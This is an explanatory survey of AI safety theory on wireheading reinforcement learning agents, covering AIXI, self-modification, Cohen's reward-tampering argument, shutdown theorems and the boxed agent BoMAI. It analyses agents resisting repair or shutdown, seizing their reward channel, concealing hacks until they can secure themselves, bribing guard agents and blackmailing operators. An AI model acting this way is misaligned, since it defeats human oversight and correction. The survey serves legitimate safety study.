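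Theorem 11 extends this to all the hypotheses that AIXI considers. For any fixed sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying in the next step goes to zero, even if the environment is risky. The result also describes an agent that happens to last a long time, because the proof bounds AIXI's total prediction error in the safe version of the environment, where the agent always survives. The theorem is therefore meaningful even if the hazard is constant and the agent will certainly die before it reaches any limit.

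This can make a wireheaded agent careless. Suppose the agent with the two hypotheses has γ = 0.99 and can remove the hazard by giving up stimulation for ten steps. It would do so at the start. If the opportunity arises only after it has survived 119 steps or more, it will refuse, because it now considers the hazard too improbable to justify giving up ten steps of reward, even though the hazard itself has not changed. A suicidal agent can make the corresponding mistake about its attempts to die. If it starts out thinking that a method is equally likely to work 10% of the time or never, 20 failures will reduce its belief that the method can work to 11%.

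The theorems apply only to the actions that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. With non-negative rewards, AIXI never jumps. As long as it doesn't jump, an environment with a deadly cliff and one with a harmless cliff predict the same percepts, so AIXI can believe forever that a jump would kill it, even though it becomes certain that it will not die given the actions it takes.

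Unlike the false confidence, this caution protects the agent, but it can be completely unfounded. Leike and Hutter construct initial beliefs under which AIXI thinks that any departure from a particular policy will very probably lead to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as its expected reward doesn't get too close to 0, and never finds out whether hell exists. By Theorem 5, hell is worth the same as death, so the agent considers any departure about as bad as very probable death. If the policy is to stimulate itself for a reward of 1 per step, the agent has as little reason as possible to try anything else.

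### Missing probability as ignorance

Leike and Hutter also mention death as one possible interpretation of the missing probability, but add that "nothing hinges on the interpretation" because semimeasures are mainly a technical trick. For a wireheading agent, the interpretation matters a great deal because it determines what the agent compares its stimulation with.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They suggest interpreting the loss as ignorance instead. If some of the programs that AIXI considers stop making predictions, the world may well continue. On this reading, the missing 5% in the earlier example belongs to some future, but the agent has no idea which one. Its beliefs form a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing 5%.

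An agent with such a set needs a rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here means evaluating each policy by the least favourable distribution in the set. If the lowest possible reward is 0, as on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the least favourable future gives a reward of 0 at every step, the same as death. They prove that each policy then has the same value whether the agent treats the missing probability as death or treats it as ignorance and expects the worst, so the agent's choices don't show which reading it uses.

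The readings come apart in the earlier example of a safe action that gives 1 and a risky one that gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first, which Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. On the death reading, the t-th risky reward has a weight of $2^{-t}$ and the same probability of arriving, so always taking the risk is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

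and always playing safe is worth 1.

This result depends on the order of events within a step. Suppose the reward arrives first and the agent then faces the 1/2 chance of death. For a general discount factor γ, with a weight of 1 on the first reward, the safe policy is worth 1/(1−γ) and the risky one

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma/2}.$$

The risky policy is better if γ is below 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter's weights correspond to γ = 1/2, so the agent would now choose the risky policy, which is worth 4/3 on their scale. If death comes before the reward, the safe policy is better for every γ above 0.

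On the ignorance reading, the answer depends on the lowest reward that the agent thinks possible. The perilous environment has only the rewards 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow the missing percept is 1 in every step, which is worth 1 in total. Let Q be the value of always taking the risk. Half the time the agent gets 2 with a weight of 1/2 and then faces the same situation at half the weight. In the other half it counts on 1. Therefore

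$$Q=\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{Q}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\cdot 1,$$

which gives Q = 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. If the lowest possible reward were ℓ, the risky policy would be worth (2/3)(1 + ℓ), so the agent should take the risk whenever ℓ is above 1/2.

On this reading, the death reward is the lowest possible reward. It shifts with the rest of the scale, so adding a constant to every reward no longer changes what the agent does. A wireheaded agent with rewards from −1 to 0 would treat missing probability as a chance of receiving −1 forever, and would guard against it just as carefully as an agent with rewards from 0 to 1. The tripwire would never work, because even an agent receiving very low rewards could not expect death to bring anything better than the lowest reward on its scale.

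Wyeth and Hutter find a technical advantage in the ignorance reading. Under suitable conditions a program can approximate the worst-case value from below, getting ever closer to it. On the death reading this can fail if some rewards are negative. But they also point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the probabilities instead. Normalising would remove the danger from the perilous environment altogether, since the agent would expect to receive 2 in every step:

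| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking the risk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death before the reward arrives | 2/3 | Safe |
| Death after the reward arrives | 4/3 | Risky |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Normalised away | 2 | Risky |

The agent can't test these treatments against experience, because it never observes what follows a missing percept. If its designers normalise the probabilities, a wireheaded agent will ignore this kind of danger and protect itself only against threats that it expects to experience as a lower reward.

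## What has to survive: the agent's code, its goals or the stream of reward

Two papers from 2011 seem to conflict on whether a reward-maximising agent would protect itself. In the delusion box paper, the reward-maximising agent guards its code as carefully as a survival agent does. The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal reward if it turns itself into a simpleton that always takes the same action. According to the description on LessWrong, a utility-maximising agent would accept, and so give up its code.

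(Read-only access to the agent's code is enough for the environment to make such an offer, because it can check whether the agent has become a simpleton and set the reward accordingly.)

### What arrives after the change

The two settings differ in the reward after the simpleton takes control. In the special case from the delusion box paper, the simpleton sets the box to output 0, whereas in the gambit it gets the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau define their agent by a formula that predicts each later action from the program that will be running at that point, but adds up rewards in the same way regardless of which program receives them. The agent's code therefore has value only through the reward it brings in.

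If the agent would get r per step by keeping its code and s per step as a simpleton, changing gains it (s − r)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and 0.8 as the reward for ordinary work, the cases compare as follows:

| Situation | Reward if it keeps its code | Reward as a simpleton | Gain from changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion box, simpleton gets 0 | 1 | 0 | −100 |
| Gambit, agent still working | 0.8 | 1 | +20 |
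| Gambit, agent already wireheaded | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row resolves most of the conflict. An agent with a delusion box already gets the reward that the gambit offers, and it has kept its intelligence. An agent has a reason to accept the gambit only if its reward isn't yet saturated.

The table assumes that the simpleton is as safe as the original agent, which is unlikely because a simpleton can't react to threats. Suppose the working agent faces no danger while it keeps its intelligence, but that its stream of reward as a simpleton would have a hazard of p per step. It should accept the gambit only if

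$$p < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right).$$

With r = 0.8, the limit is about 0.25% per step at γ = 0.99 and 0.0025% at γ = 0.9999. The wireheaded agent has r = 1, so its limit is 0 and it has a reason to refuse any extra danger.

An agent might also make the simpleton's future safe before it accepts the offer. If the hazard for an unprotected simpleton is 1% per step, accepting at once is worth 50.3 at γ = 0.99 and refusing is worth 80. But if the offer stays open and the agent can remove the hazard with ten steps of preparation, while still earning 0.8 per step, preparing and then accepting is worth 98.1. The agent would act like a survival agent for ten steps and then give up its ability to protect itself.

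According to LessWrong, an agent that wrongly believes it is facing the gambit would also do very badly, because it could not act again to recover. If a false offer leaves the working agent with 0 forever, it needs to be more than 80% sure that the offer is genuine.

The survival agent would refuse the gambit on any terms, because its utility depends on its code staying exactly the same. It would even refuse a correction that only made it run faster. A reward maximiser would accept that correction if it expected more reward from it.

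### Changing the goal instead of the reward

An agent that can rewrite itself can also get a perfect score by changing the function that evaluates what it receives, without touching the reward channel. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case. The agent in the paper gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future utility by a constant factor γ. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. An ordinary reinforcement learner is the special case in which utility equals the last reward received.

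Their example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it should do so depends on which utility function it uses to judge later steps and which policy it expects to follow in them.

- A hedonistic agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have by then.
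- An ignorant agent judges later steps by its current utility function and assumes that it will go on following its current policy, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will have after the change.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the program averages 0.5 per step by its original utility function. After the switch it would no longer care about chess and would average only 0.1 by that function, starting with its next move. At γ = 0.99, the values are:

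| Agent | Keeping the chess goal | Switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | 50 | 10.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, whatever has happened before. Utility can't exceed 1 in any step, and the new function gives 1 in every step, so switching earns the highest possible total, 1/(1−γ). The proof depends on the upper limit on utility, as did Ring and Orseau's argument for using the delusion box. It also assumes that the agent can make the switch and knows what the switch does.

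The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself because it doesn't take into account that the change will affect what it does later. It might make the switch or damage its own circuits, and it has no reason to protect its code, however much it values future reward. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant in this sense if their designers assume that actions can never affect the agent itself.

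### Whether the switched agent tries to survive

Everitt and colleagues list turning into a survival agent as the main risk of hedonistic self-modification. But their theorem establishes only that the agent will modify itself this way. In the worst case they describe, the modified agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false utility. They also mention more benign cases in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down, but they leave open what determines which case occurs.

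Whether the switched agent avoids shutdown can depend on how death is valued. In the model, the probabilities of the possible next percepts always sum to 1, so the agent's history never ends, and the new utility function assigns 1 to every history. If shutdown is just another event in that history, the steps after it still score 1 each, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. If shutdown instead ends the history and the missing steps count as 0, every further step of life is worth 1, so the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

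The hedonistic agent may also want to prevent repairs. If there is a 1% chance per step that the designers restore the chess goal and fix the bug, returning the agent to a reward of 0.5 per step, its value at γ = 0.99 falls from 100 to about 75. A 1% chance per step of shutdown would lower it to about 50 if the agent counts shutdown as 0 reward per step, and wouldn't lower it at all if the agent counts shutdown as 1. An agent of the second kind would resist repair but let someone switch it off.

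If the agent became realistic after the switch, even the repair wouldn't matter to it, because it would evaluate the repaired future with its present function, which returns 1 whatever happens.

### Keeping the goal without keeping the code

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless by the standard of the agent's original utility function. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts as well as the first would have in all the situations it actually reaches. The agent considers every percept possible, so a new policy that acted worse after even one of them would have a lower expected utility, and the agent wouldn't choose it. Unlike the agent in Hibbard's earlier result, which modifies itself only for a strict improvement, this one can choose any of several equally good policies.

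The proof assumes that the original utility function and the agent's beliefs about the world don't depend on the modifications themselves. It doesn't require the agent to keep its code. If the chess program could replace itself with a stronger one that averaged 0.9 from the next move on, the replacement would be worth 89.6 to it, compared with 50 for staying as it is. A realistic agent would accept the replacement, because it only needs to preserve something that pursues its original goal. For the same reason, it has an incentive to resist designers who want to correct that goal. If it learns its goal over time, it may also rewrite itself to stop learning.

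A realistic agent can still wirehead. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the board program so that it reports wins that never happened. An agent whose goal is simply to receive reward can seize the reward channel without changing that goal.

The Simpleton Gambit therefore has two versions for a realistic agent whose utility is its reward. If the simpleton will receive a reward of 1 per step, the agent accepts, because its current utility function counts that reward. If the simpleton will receive little reward but have a utility function that scores everything as 1, the agent refuses. A hedonistic agent would accept both versions.

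### When the number of remaining steps decides

Heinisch had considered the second version in 2012, with an agent whose utility function can change from one step to the next. She describes the function as goals displayed on a screen, and asks what an agent should maximise if it knows that the display will change. She compares three answers:

- Agent 1 pursues the goals on the screen now and acts as if they will stay there.
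- Agent 2 adds up the utility that the screen will show at each later step, using the goals displayed at that step.
- Agent 3 judges the whole history by the goals displayed at the end.

Agent 1 is close to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, and Agent 2 to their hedonistic one. Heinisch says that Agent 3 will definitely accept the gambit. Even if only one step remains, the final utility function will assign maximum utility to everything, including the moment the agent gave up its intelligence.

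Agent 2 has to weigh a present loss against later gains. It judges the cost of accepting by its current utility function and the benefits by the function it will have afterwards. In a comment below the post, Heinisch says that she is fairly sure it will accept, but that this depends heavily on how many steps are left. If accepting costs L in the present step, and refusing would bring r in each of n further steps instead of the maximum of 1, Agent 2 should accept when

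$$n(1-r) > L.$$

For example, suppose that r = 0.8 and that utility can fall far enough below 0 for the loss, measured by the agent's current goals, to be 10. Agent 2 is indifferent with 50 steps left and accepts with 51. Discounting at γ = 0.99 raises the minimum number of steps for it to accept to 70. Discounting also limits the total gain to 19.8 however long the future is, so the agent would always refuse if the present loss were 20.

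Heinisch compares this to people who choose bliss over the power to shape their future, especially if they have few opportunities to use that power. Such people have a low r in the formula.

Agent 1's decision is harder to predict. Heinisch doubts the agent could work out how changing its goals would affect its later choices. The two futures would look almost the same to it except for what the screen displays, so its choice would depend on whether its current goals include a preference about the display.

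One commenter on her post illustrates the problem with a game in which the agent sends two letters in turn, each A or B. Under its original goals, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. After the first letter, a program swaps the agent's values for AA and AB. Not foreseeing the swap, the agent sends A and expects to send A again. Its changed self then sends B, and the result is worth −1 by the original goals. If the agent had foreseen the swap, it would have sent B first, and its changed self would have sent B again, for a result worth 1.

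Another commenter proposed a fourth agent that does foresee this. It judges outcomes by its current goals but predicts that its later selves will choose by different ones. It is nearly the same as the realistic agent, and the commenter notes that it refuses the gambit so that its present goals will be satisfied in the future. The commenter also describes it as a set of agents playing a game, one for each possible utility function. Lattimore and Hutter treated an agent with shifting discount weights in much the same way.

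### Agents that make small mistakes

The guarantee for realistic agents holds only if they choose the best available action every time, which no practical system can do in a complicated world. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens if the agent falls slightly short of this. They kept utility per step between 0 and 1 and considered four kinds of error: imperfect choice of actions, a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and a discount factor that is too low.

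Only imperfect choice can get worse over time. Suppose that the agent's choice at the start is worth at most ε less than the best one. If it rewrites itself in a way that will lose an amount δ of discounted utility, measured from step t, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent may therefore accept any change for which this is no more than ε. The expected loss at step t can be as large as

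$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second, which is everything the agent could have achieved. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the initial error is 0.1% of the maximum of 100, but the loss can reach 100% by step 689. With the same relative error at the start, the loss can be total by step 67 at γ = 0.9, and only after about 69,000 steps at γ = 0.9999. Steeper discounting allows a faster decline because it gives a distant disaster less weight at the start.

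This is a worst case, though Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of it. They stress that not every such agent will do this badly. The limit also applies only on average. A change that ruins the agent's whole future after one very unlikely percept may cost less than ε in expectation, and if that percept occurs, the agent loses everything. (The paper's example seems to attach the ruin to the likely percept by mistake.)

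The other errors have a constant limit because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards. An agent with the wrong discount factor has no reason to give its successors a worse one, so they make the same mistake that it does. At γ = 0.99, with invented error sizes, the upper limits on the loss as a share of the maximum are:

| Error | At step 1 | At step 460 | At step 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
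| Initial choice up to 0.1 short of the best | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.001 per step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.001 per step | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| γ = 0.99 where 0.999 would be correct | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A wrong discount factor can therefore do a great deal of harm even if the harm never grows. The 87% comes from the example of a wireheaded agent that will certainly die in 69 steps unless it spends all of them building a perfect defence, during which it gets no reward. At γ = 0.99, carrying on and then dying is worth 50.02 and building is worth 49.98, so the agent carries on. At the correct factor of 0.999, carrying on is worth 67 and building is worth 933, a difference of about 87% of the maximum of 1,000.

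Tětek and colleagues prove the discounting result only for agents that are too impatient, though they say the same method would work for agents that are too patient. They also assume a constant γ. An agent with a moving window, like Ring and Orseau's, ignores steps that its later selves will count, so it might have a reason to change how they weigh the future.

How much the exponential decline matters depends on why the designers discounted. If they care less about later utility, the loss is never more than ε by their own standard. The decline is a serious problem if they discounted for practical reasons, such as making the calculation manageable, but still care about the agent's long-term performance. Tětek and colleagues think this second case is more likely.

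Self-modification could also erode a wireheaded agent's concern for its own survival. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a tolerated loss ε = 0.1, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step might adopt code that will later drop all its defences and let it die just before step 689. Discounted to the start, the loss is only 0.099, which is within ε. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and that stayed within 0.1 of the best choice at every step, would still defend itself at step 689, because by dying then it would lose 100.

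## How the assumptions shape arguments about danger

People who worry about advanced AI disagree on whether a wireheaded agent would threaten anyone. Some expect it to be harmless because it already has the highest reward it can get. Others expect it to seize resources that people need and use them to protect its reward. Both sides can use the same mathematics and reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how far ahead the agent looks, what it must give up to protect its reward, and how people respond when they notice what it is doing.

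### The harmless wirehead

In many stories about AI takeovers, a program rewarded for making paperclips turns the world into paperclips. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why a superintelligent program wouldn't increase the reward number directly, which would be faster and surer. The post suggests that advanced AI would most often fail by "bricking" itself, meaning it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. Designers could put safeguards around the reward channel, but a more intelligent agent would get past them and brick itself too.

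The theory gives this view more support than the post does. An agent whose reward is already at its maximum can gain nothing from the world except more time at that maximum, whereas a paperclip maker can always use more metal. If the agent learns by comparing the rewards of different actions, it has no differences to learn from once every action brings a reward of 1. An agent like AIXI also grows more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, so it may see less reason to defend itself over time. It can't defend itself at all if it wireheads by turning itself into a simpleton.

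A reply to the post links to a discussion of hackable rewards as a "safety valve". If designers left the reward channel easy to reach, an agent that became too capable might disable itself before it did any damage. The tripwire based on negative rewards has a similar purpose, but it leads the agent to destroy itself, whereas an agent that hacks its reward keeps running.

### The secured reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the opposite in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (*AI Magazine*, 2022). *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, gives general readers their conclusion that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

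In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the number, software reads it, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which it is the number the camera films. Both models fit the past equally well as long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

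A clever agent can find out which model of its reward is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and make sure that nobody ever interferes.

The argument makes six assumptions:

| Assumption | What it mainly concerns |
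|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do | Understanding of the world |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | Planning horizon |
| 3. It doesn't start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one | Initial beliefs |
| 4. Experiments that tell the two models apart cost little | Cost of action, planning horizon |
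| 5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward | Ability to prevail |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win | Ability to prevail |

Cohen doesn't claim that all six assumptions must hold. The third probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game. The second and fourth depend on the agent's horizon. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards shouldn't test a hypothesis that it considers a billion times less likely than its rival. A test that takes ten steps without reward uses up 65% of the total discount weight at γ = 0.9, but only 10% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.9999.

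Under the last two assumptions, wireheading leads to a conflict with people. Cohen describes a contest over energy, in which the agent would use all it could get to build a fortress around the process that provides its reward, while people need some of that energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* also presents this competition for resources as the main conclusion.

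When the interviewer suggested that the agent might just seal itself off with its sheets of paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. He said that if the agent could raise its probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so.

Cohen also doubts that designers could use other AI agents as guards. A very advanced agent could offer the guards maximal reward for ever, and guards that maximise reward would have no reason to refuse. The reward bound makes this bargain easy, because two agents receiving the maximum reward don't need to take anything from each other, and the same defence against comets protects both. If their rewards had no upper limit, each might still have a use for the other's resources.

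### The size of the gain and its cost

If failure brings no reward at all, the improvement in Cohen's example raises the value of the agent's future by 0.00009%. The hazard formula also gives a small gain. At γ = 0.99, removing a hazard of one in a million per step raises the value of a saturated agent's reward stream from 99.99R to 100R. This is an increase of about 0.01%, or about 1% of a single step's reward.

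A strict maximiser takes this gain, however small, if it gives up no reward to get it. If it has to give up one step of stimulation, it refuses, because that step is worth about a hundred times as much as the added safety. It would give up a step only if γ were above about 0.999. As a rule of thumb, an agent will give up one step of reward to remove a hazard p only if its effective horizon is longer than 1/√p steps.

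The case for harmlessness is right that the gains are tiny, but as Cohen correctly points out, tiny gains are enough for an agent that loses nothing by pursuing them. He says that people feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this feeling into an agent that picks actions to maximise reward.

Designers could try to limit how much energy an agent acquires by deducting from its reward. Suppose x units of energy reduce the hazard to 0.001/x per step, and each unit brings a single deduction of a ten-thousandth of one step's reward. The agent should then acquire about 315 units at γ = 0.99 and about 31,600 at γ = 0.9999, so the amount grows in proportion to its horizon. Without a deduction, the agent always gains from more energy. But an agent that controls its reward channel can overwrite the deduction. It is then restrained only by the loss of steps in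 which it could stimulate itself and by risks to its stream of reward.

Risks to the stream count for a great deal. An attempt to remove a hazard for good may itself get the agent destroyed, for instance if people discover what it is doing. The highest probability of destruction that a saturated agent would accept in a single attempt is γp/(1−γ+γp):

| γ | Hazard of one in a million per step | Hazard of one in a hundred per step |
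|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0009% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 99% |

An agent that people leave alone and that faces only a remote risk of accidents should therefore avoid a fight. At γ = 0.99, it would expect to lose more reward than it gained from a takeover with even one chance in 5,000 of failing. An agent that has a 1% chance per step of being switched off should fight at even odds. Whether a wireheaded agent attacks people depends heavily on whether they are the main threat to its reward, and they probably would be if they wanted the machine back.

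Cohen uses the argument for caution in another context. Asked why the agent wouldn't also alter its own code, he answers that an agent nearly certain of maximal reward for ever has less reason to do things nobody has done before, since something might go wrong. His argument about energy is strongest after the agent has won, when it can expand its defences at almost no risk and the people who needed the energy can't stop it.

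### Whether there would be a warning

The interviewer also objected that changing a line of code is much easier than taking over the world, so people should see a harmless hack first. Cohen replied that an agent that only hacked itself would run a real risk of being shut down, so its best plan is to secure itself as well. If it can't yet do that, it should do nothing that looks bad.

This reply depends on the horizon too. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step for honest work and can openly set its reward to 1 for n steps before the designers notice and destroy it. The discounted return is (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) for the hack and 0.8/(1−γ) for honest work, so the agent hacks its reward if γⁿ is below 0.2. For that, the hack must last at least 16 steps at γ = 0.9, 161 steps at γ = 0.99 and 16,094 steps at γ = 0.9999. If the designers need 1,000 steps to notice, the first two agents wirehead openly and are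 destroyed, as one would expect from the forum post, but the third keeps working until it can prevent the shutdown.

Designers can prevent most of an agent's clumsy early attempts to stimulate its own reward by setting the reward for honest work close to the cap. The remaining attempts are those the agent expects to succeed, so designers get less warning than they would if the reward for honest work were low.

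An agent that expects mild treatment would also try to hack its reward. If the designers respond to a hack by repairing the reward channel and putting the agent back to work at its old reward, the agent loses nothing by trying, except perhaps a better opportunity later, since the designers will presumably have fixed the weakness it used.

### Theorems about power and shutdown

Two sets of theorems often appear in these debates, although they concern goals in general and not wireheading. One comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, which examines what would be best under most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a fixed environment.

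As an invented example, an agent can shut down or go to any of three other states, and it will then stay where it is for ever. If all four are equally close and their rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is the best choice in a quarter of cases. The discount factor matters if the other three are further away. If reaching them takes d extra steps without reward, the probability that shutdown is best is

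$$1-\tfrac34\gamma^d.$$

At γ = 0.99, this is 26% for one extra step and 55% for 50 extra steps. The delay makes no difference to an agent that maximises average reward, so its figure stays at 25%.

Turner and colleagues describe each policy by a vector f(γ) that lists its discounted number of visits to each state. The return is the dot product of this vector and the reward vector. A visit vector is "non-dominated" if it gives a higher return than every alternative for some reward vector and some discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that their passage on why agents tend to avoid shutdown relies on Corollary 6.14, a result without discounting. That result therefore can't show how far a short horizon would weaken the tendency.

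Another of their results, Proposition E.30, concerns discounting directly. Take any reward function and any γ between 0 and 1. For any other discount factor γ* in that range, there is a second reward function with exactly the same optimal policies and the same optimal values. If V(s) is the optimal value of state s under the original pair, one such function is

$$R'(s)=V(s)-\gamma^*\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

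where s′ is the next state. The agent still picks the action that leads to the highest expected V, so it behaves as before.

A short-sighted agent can therefore act like a patient one if its rewards make up for the difference. In the earlier example of a ten-step defence project against a 1% hazard, an agent with γ = 0.99 builds and one with γ = 0.9 does not. The proposition gives rewards that would make the second agent build, because they reward the building steps themselves. The last building step brings 8.9, almost as much as the 10 per step that the agent gets once it is safe. An agent with ordinary goals might well have rewards like these. A wireheaded agent does not, because it gets the maximum reward when it stimulates itself and nothing when it can't. So a low γ doesn't guarantee that agents in general will ignore the long term, but it does have the effects already calculated for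 a wireheaded agent.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises three objections to Turner and colleagues. First, they argue for shutdown avoidance, not for the broader claim that agents will pursue their goals catastrophically. Second, feasible technical fixes might remove the threat they describe. Third, what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour is weak evidence of how an agent with particular values will behave. The third objection is especially strong for a wireheaded agent, because its reward function is known. It gets a reward of 1 in every state in which it controls the reward channel, so it has no preference among those states, and power is useful to it only for reducing the hazard.

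The other theorems come from the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his assumptions. He considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of outcomes that it likes better, satisfies a weak version of the independence axiom of decision theory, and plans by working backwards from its last choice. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without the press to what it expects after it, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

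This theorem is not stated in terms of reward or discounting, but it applies to a wireheaded agent once the death reward is fixed. The agent prevents the press if its saturated reward is above the death reward and causes it if below. If the two are equal, the agent is indifferent, and the theorem doesn't determine what it will do.

Thornley argues that patience trades off against the ability to shut an agent down, because a more patient agent will give up more to influence the shutdown button. For a wireheaded agent, this sacrifice is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent will die after its next reward unless it starts work now and goes k steps without stimulation, after which it is safe forever. The work is worth doing if γᵏ/(1−γ) is above 1, so the agent will accept up to 21 unrewarded steps at γ = 0.9, 458 at γ = 0.99 and about 92,100 at γ = 0.9999.

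*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that many agents would favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions, since many would expect to achieve more by staying active. It then considers separately whether this supports a claim about catastrophe. As with Cohen's comet, the agent in the theorem acts on any preference, however slight, and the slightest preferences justify only precautions that use very few resources and carry very little risk.

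### Episodes in a sealed room

If the danger comes from long horizons, designers could try shortening them. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't try to take over the world. Discounting is an imprecise way to shorten the horizon because it still gives distant rewards some weight, whereas a fixed end date gives no weight to rewards after it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a fixed horizon with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model it considers most probable and follows the policy that maximises its reward for that episode alone. If the operator presses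 the button to open the door, the episode ends at once and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The episode's rewards are therefore fixed before the operator can do anything outside, so BoMAI gains nothing from power over the outside world.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from such an episode, and the probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

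They also found a way the setup could fail. BoMAI might give some weight to the proximal model, in which its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and might expect that it could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would change that number. This model would fit all past experience as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory, and it would give BoMAI an incentive to influence the outside world.

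BoMAI makes such models less probable from the start. A model needs additional memory to predict how outside events during an episode affect the reward, so BoMAI multiplies each model's initial weight by a number β below 1 for every memory cell it uses within an episode. At β = 0.01, five extra cells reduce a model's initial weight by a factor of ten billion.

The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the reward for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI will use only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. The guarantee requires that:

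- the true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers,
- any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory within an episode than the true one,
- no information leaves the room while the door is closed, and
- nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

Cohen and colleagues offer only modest evidence for the condition on memory. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The condition on tampering matters a great deal because it rules out wireheading from inside the room.

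The theorem also doesn't cover the period before BoMAI settles on benign models. For that period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that its reward stops when the door opens, and will learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

BoMAI has a small interest in survival. If it is getting a reward of 1 per step and 50 steps remain, it loses 50 if the operator opens the door, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues consider a more serious possibility, that it might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

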